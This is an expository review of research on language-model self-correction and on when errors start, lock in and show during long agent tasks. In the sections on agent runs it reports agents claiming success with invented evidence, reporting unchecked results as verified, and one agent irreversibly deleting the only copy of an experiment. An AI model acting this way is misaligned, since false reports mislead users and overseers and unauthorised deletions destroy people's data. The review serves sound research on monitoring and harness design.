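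*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates both the method and how little data it can leave. A coding agent reviewed its own fixes for 500 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. Of these fixes, 405 worked before and after the review, 85 failed both times, 8 went from failing to working, and 2 went from working to failing. An earlier tally had wrongly marked the 2 fixes that stopped working as solved. Both still passed all the tests of older functions, 40 in one case and 25 in the other, and failed only the test for the problem the agent was meant to solve.

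These counts give c = 8/93, or 8.6 per cent, and γ = 2/407, or 0.5 per cent, for a gain of 1.2 percentage points. But only ten outcomes changed. If each change were equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Stav and colleagues used McNemar's test, which makes this comparison. Better agents need larger trials because they produce fewer wrong outputs from which to estimate c. For example, 200 tasks at a success rate of 0.95 contain only ten wrong outputs.

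### When to skip the revision

The basic rule is to skip the revision if (1 − p)c − pγ is zero or negative on a sample that resembles the agent's real work. Reitich tested the rule on arithmetic problems that had not been used to estimate the rates. It ruled out Mistral's help for Llama at every level of difficulty, so Llama's average success rate stayed at 0.849. Accepting the help every time would have cut it to 0.649.

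A small gain may not be enough either. Breaking something that works is often worse than leaving an error in place, because people may already rely on the working version. Zhang suggests giving corruptions a weight, λ, and subtracting the cost of the extra computation:

value of revising = (1 − p)c − λpγ − cost

In the SWE-bench trial, the 8 repairs outweigh the 2 losses only if a loss does less than four times as much harm as a repair does good, even before counting the resources the review uses. In a smaller comparison from the same work, the agent solved 33 of 44 tasks both with and without the review, which took almost 14 minutes per task on average.

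Revision should also be compared with a fresh attempt, because if it does no better, the model gains nothing from looking at its first answer again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models either revise their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions or answer again without seeing the first attempt. Over ten repeats, four models did about equally well both ways, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised.

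The harness can also decide case by case whether to revise, using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B on BoolQ, Zhang reports an accuracy of 80.8 per cent with no revision, 72.3 per cent with revision every time and 86.0 per cent with a trained filter that chose which answers to revise. But on a test of causal reasoning, the filter for Qwen3-Coder 30B left accuracy at 56.1 per cent, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7 per cent. A filter therefore has to beat both always revising and never revising on tasks that were not used to train it. Zhang could not confirm for all of these results that the test tasks were kept out of training, so the results are better treated as a reason to try a filter than as an estimate of how much it would help.

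If a reliable test can tell which outputs already work, the harness should leave those alone and send only the failures back for revision.

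## What language models correct without outside help

Often no reliable test exists, and only the model that did the work is available to review it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how useful this self-review is. Their results depend on the model and, to a surprising extent, on the experimental setup.

### Early hopes in 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) used a single model to write an answer, write feedback on it and then rewrite the answer using the feedback. The model could repeat this up to four times, with its earlier drafts and comments still in its input. Over seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average.

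The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of taste, such as writing an engaging reply in a conversation. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent, and GPT-3.5's did not improve at all. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than 5 points. So the models could fix some wrong answers but rarely detected them.

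*Reflexion* (2023) applied a similar idea to agents. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the input for the next attempt. Success rates rose by 22 points on household tasks in a text-based game, by 20 points on questions that require combining several facts, and by up to 11 points on Python programming. But the model did not have to detect its own failures, because the environment supplied a score or success signal. The results are good evidence that models can use external feedback, but they provide little evidence about whether models can correct themselves without it.

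### GPT-4 reviews its own arithmetic

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (October 2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers without outside help. GPT-4 answered 200 grade-school problems, reviewed each answer and then answered again. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two. When the researchers used the answer key to limit the reviews to wrong answers, the total rose to 195.

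The first review may have spoiled 8 right answers and fixed none, or spoiled as many as 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, a split of 8 to 0 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, but a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur about 17 per cent of the time. The totals alone therefore don't show whether the drop was more than chance. In the run with the answer key, GPT-4 fixed four of its nine wrong answers. If the unaided review fixed no more than four, it spoiled between 8 and 12 right ones.

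Other models lost far more accuracy. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent on the mathematics. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer can push it towards another option, especially when the wrong options look relevant. The drop also varied with the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo went from 183 right answers to 176 when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 182 when asked to verify the answer and explain.

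Huang and colleagues also repeated a task from *Self-Refine*, writing text that contains a long list of given words. With the original prompts, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. But the request for feedback described the task more fully than the request for the first draft. When they put the full instructions into the first request, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

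In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (June 2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found similar problems across much of the field. Some experiments used information that a real user would not have. *Reflexion*, for example, checked answers to factual questions against the answer key. Other experiments made the first attempt needlessly bad. Some studies of harmful text asked the model to avoid harm only in the revision, and *Self-Refine* gave the model faulty examples for some first attempts but good ones for the revisions.

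Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, in a fair test, that models can correct themselves on general tasks when the feedback comes only from prompting the model. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also argued that researchers should try strong review prompts before reporting that self-correction fails, and noted that most had used simple ones.

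### The same error in someone else's words

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, keeping everything else the same. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

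Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its success rate when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 55.6 per cent of cases when the error is the user's and in 36.3 per cent when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent over 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

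Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57 to 90 per cent, almost the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with reasoning training. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical answer in ordinary training collections contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm" that signal a change of mind, because people prefer polished answers. Solutions written by reasoning models contain dozens. Further training on only 5,306 of these solutions cut the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76 per cent.

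Every case in the experiment contained an error, so it could not show whether adding "Wait" spoils right answers, and it does not justify a harness that adds the word to everything. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested the effect of doubt after both right and wrong steps by inserting statements of confidence into the working of four small open models as they solved mathematics problems. After a wrong step, a statement of 10 per cent confidence led to 3.7 to 22.5 points more corrections than one of 95 per cent. After a right step, expressing doubt lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. None of the four models could detect its own errors while working, so none could limit the doubt to wrong steps.

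The 64.5 per cent also applies only to errors that Tsui planted. When models saw errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have known enough to catch more, since a model can also fail to use its knowledge on someone else's error. Still, the result suggests that presenting an agent's work to it as a stranger's will reveal only a modest share of its errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that this relabelling mostly helps standard models and does little for models that already flag their errors. Each setting had only 30 trials, and the method requires someone to have already located the suspect statement.

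### What reasoning models do after their first answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before its final answer. In this working, the model often expresses doubt about a step, checks it or starts again. Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models, which makes them the most promising candidates for unaided self-correction.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often these passages change the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models. A separate language model marked each point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the answer before them. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Accuracy rose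 by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first answer to the last, while reflection used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens.

The 2 per cent is a share of all reflections, including those that followed a right answer and had nothing to correct, so it is not a correction rate. A model that is nearly always right at the first attempt will have few corrective reflections, however good it is at correcting. The change in accuracy is more informative. It was positive for all eight models, unlike in the results that Huang and colleagues had reported two years earlier.

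Kang and colleagues also treat everything before a model's first answer as part of its first attempt, so they don't count cases where it goes back and fixes a wrong step midway. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) looked for corrections anywhere in the working. Some followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check. Others began when the model expressed doubt about a step with no obvious fault. Ordinary models almost never made corrections of the second kind, but four reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families made them consistently. The study counted only solutions that ended with the right answer, so it shows that these corrections happen but not how often the doubt was misplaced.

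Training models to check their answers may improve their first answers more than their later ones. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on six answers per solution scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and corrections for 0.3.

### Training a model to correct itself

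The early experiments tested models that hadn't been trained to correct themselves, so their poor results are not very surprising. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the skill directly with a method called SCoRe, which they describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

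Simpler methods had failed. A model trained on examples of corrected answers learned to fix the errors in those examples but not the different errors it made itself. Another version of this training taught the model to leave every answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had much the same result, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct errors.

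SCoRe works in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. The only way to score better is to revise better. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is α when the model fixes a wrong answer, −α when it spoils a right one, and 0 when it leaves the answer as it was.

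The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, with the published percentages converted to counts and rates.

| | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 263 | 300 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 23 | 29 |
| Right answers spoiled | 79 | 7 |
| Right at the second attempt | 207 | 322 |
| Correction rate | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Corruption rate | 30.0% | 2.3% |

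Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On programming tasks, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 on the second. The training covered a single round of revision and needed tasks with known answers or tests, although the trained model can revise without them.

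Later work has extended the approach to reasoning models. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own critiques, keeping only those that judged an answer correctly. They then rewarded reflections that a stronger model rated as truthful, specific and useful. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose from 55.6 to 63.1 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. But they measured effective reflection as the share of reflection words that appear in right answers, which cannot show whether the model corrected more errors or made fewer. *BiVerify* (2026) does count corrections for its own procedure, which checks mathematical solutions both forwards and backwards. Checking in both directions produced 51 more corrections than checking forwards alone, and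 each method changed 22 right answers to wrong ones.

There is also evidence that models already have some of what self-correction requires. Gemma's internal activity carried information about its errors that its stated confidence did not. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes studies that found signs in particular layers of reasoning models of whether an answer was right. Other studies it cites found the internal pattern that drives backtracking in models before any reasoning training. That would explain why a single word or a few thousand examples can make such a difference to self-correction.

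Identifying an error may not be enough for a model to correct it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their own faulty reasoning along with the right answer, and asked them to write a hint for another attempt without giving the answer away. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, and models with reasoning training gained no more than the others. The researchers do not extend this conclusion to larger models.

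### Do stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that less accurate models correct a larger share of their own errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models solved the same 500 grade-school problems, chosen for their complexity, and then tried to correct their wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers | Fixed in one attempt | Fixed within three rounds |
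|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |

Li attributes the paradox to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, which a model can find by redoing the sums, whereas most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it. The explanation is plausible and resembles the finding that people correct slips more easily than mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) already cites the paradox as a finding about weaker and stronger models in general.

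The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. After one round of correction, three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The gap after three rounds is much too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that the errors differ in kind. At least 138 of GPT-3.5's errors were on problems that DeepSeek had solved at the first attempt, so GPT-3.5 had many easier problems left to fix. A fair test would compare the models on problems that both got wrong. The models also classified their own errors, which is a doubtful method when the question is how well they understand those errors. Because Li tested correction only on wrong answers, the results don't show which model would gain from revision overall.

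Another test comes from experiments in which Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so dividing the rise in accuracy by the share of answers that were wrong at first gives the correction rate over up to two rounds.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 35% | 44% |
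| Multiple-choice common sense | 57% | 19% |
| Questions combining several facts | 4% | 20% |

GPT-4, the stronger model, corrected a larger share of its errors on two of the three tasks, although the mathematics figure is based on only nine errors. GPT-3.5's rate was high on the multiple-choice questions because it changed its answers so readily that it sometimes chose the right option by chance. Without the answer key, the same habit halved its accuracy.

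Stronger models can also be better at correcting a known error. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could use a tool that identified dead links in their reports. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of the links in its final reports were dead, compared with 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1. This was not unaided self-correction, because the tool detected the errors, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that stronger models repair less.

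A strong model's errors are probably on harder problems, on average, because it solves the easier ones. Whether it corrects a smaller share of its errors depends on the task, so an operator choosing between models should measure that share.

### How far the evidence applies to current models

Much of the evidence against self-correction comes from old models. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Kamoi and colleagues covered work up to May 2024. Li's three models are about as old. Theron's experiment is recent, but the largest of its four models has under 15 billion parameters. The models in *First Try Matters* are closer to current ones, but they date from 2025 and were tested only on mathematics problems.

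Newer results are mixed. In Zhang's 2026 tests of reasoning models, revising answers raised Phi-4-reasoning's score from 74.0 to 78.3 per cent on a test of causal reasoning and gpt-oss-20b's from 82.5 to 84.1 per cent on BoolQ, though most of the models lost accuracy on BoolQ. Gemini 3 Pro also improved on logical formulas, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on BBEH after revising.

A model's accuracy can rise on a second look without the model correcting any answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) tested two large recent models, Hy3 and Nemotron. On 200 mathematics problems, Hy3's accuracy rose by 8 points after a second look. But in 28 per cent of cases, at least one of its two outputs contained no readable answer, probably because the model had reached its length limit before stating one. In the other 72 per cent, it never changed its answer. The second look gave Hy3 another chance to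 finish, and a longer limit might have done the same. The evidence is exploratory because some runs were incomplete, but it is a good reason to flag unreadable outputs in the log.

The evidence suggests that current reasoning models correct some errors while they are still working, including errors that no outside feedback has pointed out. A general request to check a finished answer usually changes little, and it may help or harm depending on the task. The steep losses of 2023 are a poor guide to what a new model will do. But none of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, and nearly all used short questions with a single right answer. An agent that has spent an hour changing files is in a different position because its earlier errors may already have had effects.

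An agent that doubts a command before sending it can still rewrite it without having changed anything, so a builder has good reason to let the model reason before consequential tool calls. Reviewing the command afterwards is harder to justify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that newer models may do better than those of 2023, but still recommends allowing another attempt only when an observation from outside the model has added new evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed.

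## When errors start, lock in and show during long agent tasks

On a long task, an agent can keep working for many steps after an error has settled the outcome. To place checks well, a builder needs to know when harmful errors tend to happen, how long the agent has to undo them and when anyone could first see them.

### Three points in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study led from University College London, measured these timings for agents that type commands into a command line and read the output. The agents attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection with automatic tests of the final result. From 3,843 runs, the researchers kept those on the 89 tasks that they had run with all 21 combinations of seven models and three harnesses. That left 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

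In each failed run, they marked three steps:

- The decisive error is the error that, looking back, determined that the run failed. It need not be the first error.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered.
- The first visible sign is the first result that shows something is wrong, such as an error message.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked every failed run and agreed closely.

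Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and locked in by about step 12. When a visible sign of the error appeared, it came at a median of about step 16, some ten steps after the typical error. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The recovery window is the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in. Its median was one step, even though subtracting the median error step from the median lock-in step gives five. The two figures can differ because the median window is calculated from the window in each run. For example, if three runs make their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 21, the median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 1 steps, with a median of 1. For the same reason, the ten steps between error and visible sign are only a rough guide to any single run.

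The windows also varied a lot in length. In 39 per cent of failed runs there was no window, while in 44 per cent it lasted three steps or more, and in a fifth it lasted more than ten. Because the windows are counted in steps, a supervisor can't tell from them how many seconds they have. Lock-in means only that the agent never recovered, so someone stepping in later might still have saved the run.

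### A change of directory that nobody checked

In one of the failed runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command left the agent where it was and printed nothing, and the agent treated the lack of output as success. At step 6, it set up a branch, again saw no output, and began building the site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6 because the agent never reconsidered its location after that.

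For the next 16 steps, the agent wrote web pages without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to add them to the repository and found that it was not working inside one. By then, 21 steps had passed since the error and 17 since lock-in. The agent could presumably still have moved the pages, so lock-in here describes what it did more than what was possible. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the problem.

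Acting on an untested assumption, as this agent did, was the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7 per cent. Another 14.9 per cent came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. These two causes, together with misreading output, ignoring warnings and acting too soon, accounted for 57.9 per cent of decisive errors. In all these cases, the agent had the information it needed or could have looked it up. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8 per cent, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest.

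A check does little good if it rests on the same assumption as the work. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a set location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got a "not found" error. This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. It then checked the folder's access rules, which were all in place even though the folder was in the wrong location.

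### What successful runs did differently

In 71 per cent of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts, so a long recovery attempt is a reason to question the diagnosis of the error.

Error signals were about as common in successful runs (74 per cent) as in failed ones (72 per cent). But the agent acted on at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92 per cent of successful runs, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs. Some of this gap probably reflects a difference in attention, but some must come from timing. A response in a failed run counts only if it came before lock-in, and the typical visible sign came after it. A successful run never locks in, so the agent can respond at any point.

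Few agents stopped once their run had locked in. The table shows what they mostly did instead and how much each behaviour added to the steps wasted after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
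| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Invented success also occurred alongside the other behaviours, and appeared in 26 per cent of failed runs overall. In 84 per cent of cases it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. A user who reads only the agent's closing message may therefore be falsely reassured about the runs that most need attention.

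Recovery looks more common in studies that count all errors, including those that did no lasting harm. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered unaided from 54.8 per cent of errors in desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and from 32.8 per cent in web tasks, in a median of three. They completed the task in 60 per cent of runs where they recovered from every error. Where they recovered from only some, they completed it in 18 per cent of runs, no better than the 21 per cent where they recovered from none.

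These results are a reason not to interrupt an agent at every error, because the agent may already be fixing the problem. Waiting two or three steps does little harm if the next actions are easy to undo. If the next action is a payment or a deletion, the harness should stop the agent before it acts.

### Evidence the agents already had

Errors also started early in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through. Most of these runs contained evidence against the error that no agent acted on. This is compatible with visible signs appearing late in the command-line runs, because contradicting evidence is often much less obvious than an error message. For example, a line on a web page may conflict with a note from twenty steps earlier, and nobody will notice unless something compares the two.

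In 32 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, that evidence was already present when the error occurred. In 41 of the 68, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. By a model's judgement, it would have been in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements or checked the model's agreement with human annotators. Human labels of the decisive step did already exist for 88 of the runs, and the model's starting point for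 the error fell within one step of the label in 59 per cent of these.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in these runs. After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5 per cent of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5 per cent. Without an error message, they caught it in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery and detection figures as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

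The averages combine very different results from software repairs and terminal tasks. In software repairs, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76 per cent of cases, yet they solved 72 per cent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests, which revealed mistakes the agents had overlooked. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks, because the environment gave them less help in finding and confirming a fix. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that good feedback can make up for poor self-monitoring.

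About 43 per cent of the failed runs built up to failure gradually, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, so some of their step numbers may be more precise than the failures justify. The two studies drew terminal runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, so their results are not fully independent.

A run can also cause permanent damage without failing. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, three quarters of them irreversible. Some occurred in runs that passed their tests. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find and completed its task. The folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Lock-in concerns only the task, so such a run would never count as locked in, even though the data could not be recovered.

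### How one error leads to the next

In the software repairs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. The difficulty of a task may cause many of its errors, so these figures don't prove that one error causes another.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones, using a deliberately simple task. Each model was given a list of words with a number beside each, and at every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. A model is more likely to make errors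 when its input contains errors it has already made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long histories better but still showed self-conditioning. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a history without errors and got worse as the researchers added errors. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the input reduced it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, possibly because their training rewarded right answers or because their input left out the reasoning from earlier turns. The task is artificial, but the researchers also report self-conditioning in agents playing a text-based household game, shopping online and answering research questions.

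The same paper gives a formula for how quickly small error rates add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs an error. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ, so the length at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99 per step, the success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it takes about 693. Repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent with p = 0.99 fixed half of its errors in time, its effective p would be 0.995, and its success rate would fall to one half after about 138 steps, twice as many as before. Self-conditioning reduces the number of steps, because p falls once the record contains errors.

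Removing errors from an agent's record can backfire if their effects remain, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused 319 runs of a planning task after an agent had stored a wrong value, then edited the record and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66 per cent of the remaining targets right with a note that named the error and gave the correct value, and 51 per cent with an uninformative note. When the researchers instead rewrote the record as if the agent had stored the correct value, the share fell from 50 to 44 per cent. The wrong value was still in place, but the record no longer gave the models a reason to fix it. A harness that shortens or tidies the record should keep any error whose effects remain.

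Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the effects of earlier errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests. Each request started a new conversation, but the code carried over from one request to the next. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Agents eventually got only 14 to 33 per cent of the failed tests to pass.

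### What is known about newer models

Zhao and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four open-weight models (Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Success rates ranged from 19 to 45 per cent across the 21 combinations of model and harness. Models have improved a great deal since, so the exact step numbers may no longer hold.

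Newer models recover more often. On desktop tasks where every model tested made errors, Duan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 per cent. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39 per cent of the chains and Claude Opus 5.5 67 per cent. But unnoticed errors still hurt Opus 5.5's performance. It succeeded on 96.5 per cent of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, and on 78.1 per cent when three or more had.

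Current agents usually fail despite checking their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed ten agents from their first complete solution to the end of the run, and found that they checked their work in 99.5 per cent of runs. They detected 61.4 per cent of wrong solutions and repaired 49.4 per cent of those they detected, so roughly 30 per cent of wrong solutions ended up right. When the agents found an error, they were correct 93 per cent of the time, but when they found none, the solution was right only 52 per cent of the time.

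### Where to place the checks

The decisive error typically comes at step 7, so a review at the end, or even every ten steps, will often come too late. It makes more sense to check the assumptions that later steps depend on when the agent makes them. After an agent changes folder, logs into an account or chooses a data source, the harness can run a read-only command to confirm that the change is what the agent thinks it is. Many decisive errors leave no recovery window, so the harness needs to check actions that are hard to undo before the agent takes them.

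The check also needs the written requirements. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor that read the opening part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run had already locked in. It caught 18.2 per cent of the locked-in cases when given only the name of the task, and 28.8 per cent when also given the main requirements. The gain was largest, from 3 to 22 per cent, where the agent had ignored a requirement. About 82 per cent of the monitor's alarms were right, but it flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before lock-in, so a monitor like this is more useful for ending hopeless runs than for helping agents recover in time.

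An agent that checks its own work needs the same requirements. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in one harness and found that 35 ended with the agent certifying its own work. In three others, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as its own test setup.

An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it needs an early check. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They scored how well this confidence separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The average was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. Agents often switch from one line of search to another, so their confidence halfway through may concern an approach they later drop. Stated confidence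 is therefore more useful for deciding whether to retry a finished task than whether to interrupt one still running.

Wang and colleagues judged which controls could have reached the errors in their 95 runs. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent left unused could have reached 74 per cent, requirements fixed at the start 67 per cent, and checks of the agent's beliefs against the environment 43 per cent. These figures don't measure how often each control would succeed. The judge in particular may struggle. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best model found the exact step in 27 per cent of software repairs and 32 per cent of terminal tasks. It came within three steps in about half of cases, close enough for a person to know where to start reading.

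For the website task, two of these checks would have taken almost no effort. The harness could have tested whether the site was in the repository, as required, after step 2 and again before accepting the finished work. The first test would have failed before there was anything to move.

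## Testing whether agents repair the damage they cause

An agent can complete its task and still cause damage, like the one that freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment. It can also undo its error but never finish the task. An evaluation that measures only task completion misses the damage in the first case and the repair in the second, so repair needs its own score.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark published in November, shows how often agents complete a task without repairing an error, or repair the error without completing the task. Agents had to carry on from a point just after an error. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 of these runs completed the task, but 40 of them left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. In customer-service tasks, Llama 3.3 70B corrected ten errors when it had a repair plan, but never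 achieved what the user had asked for.

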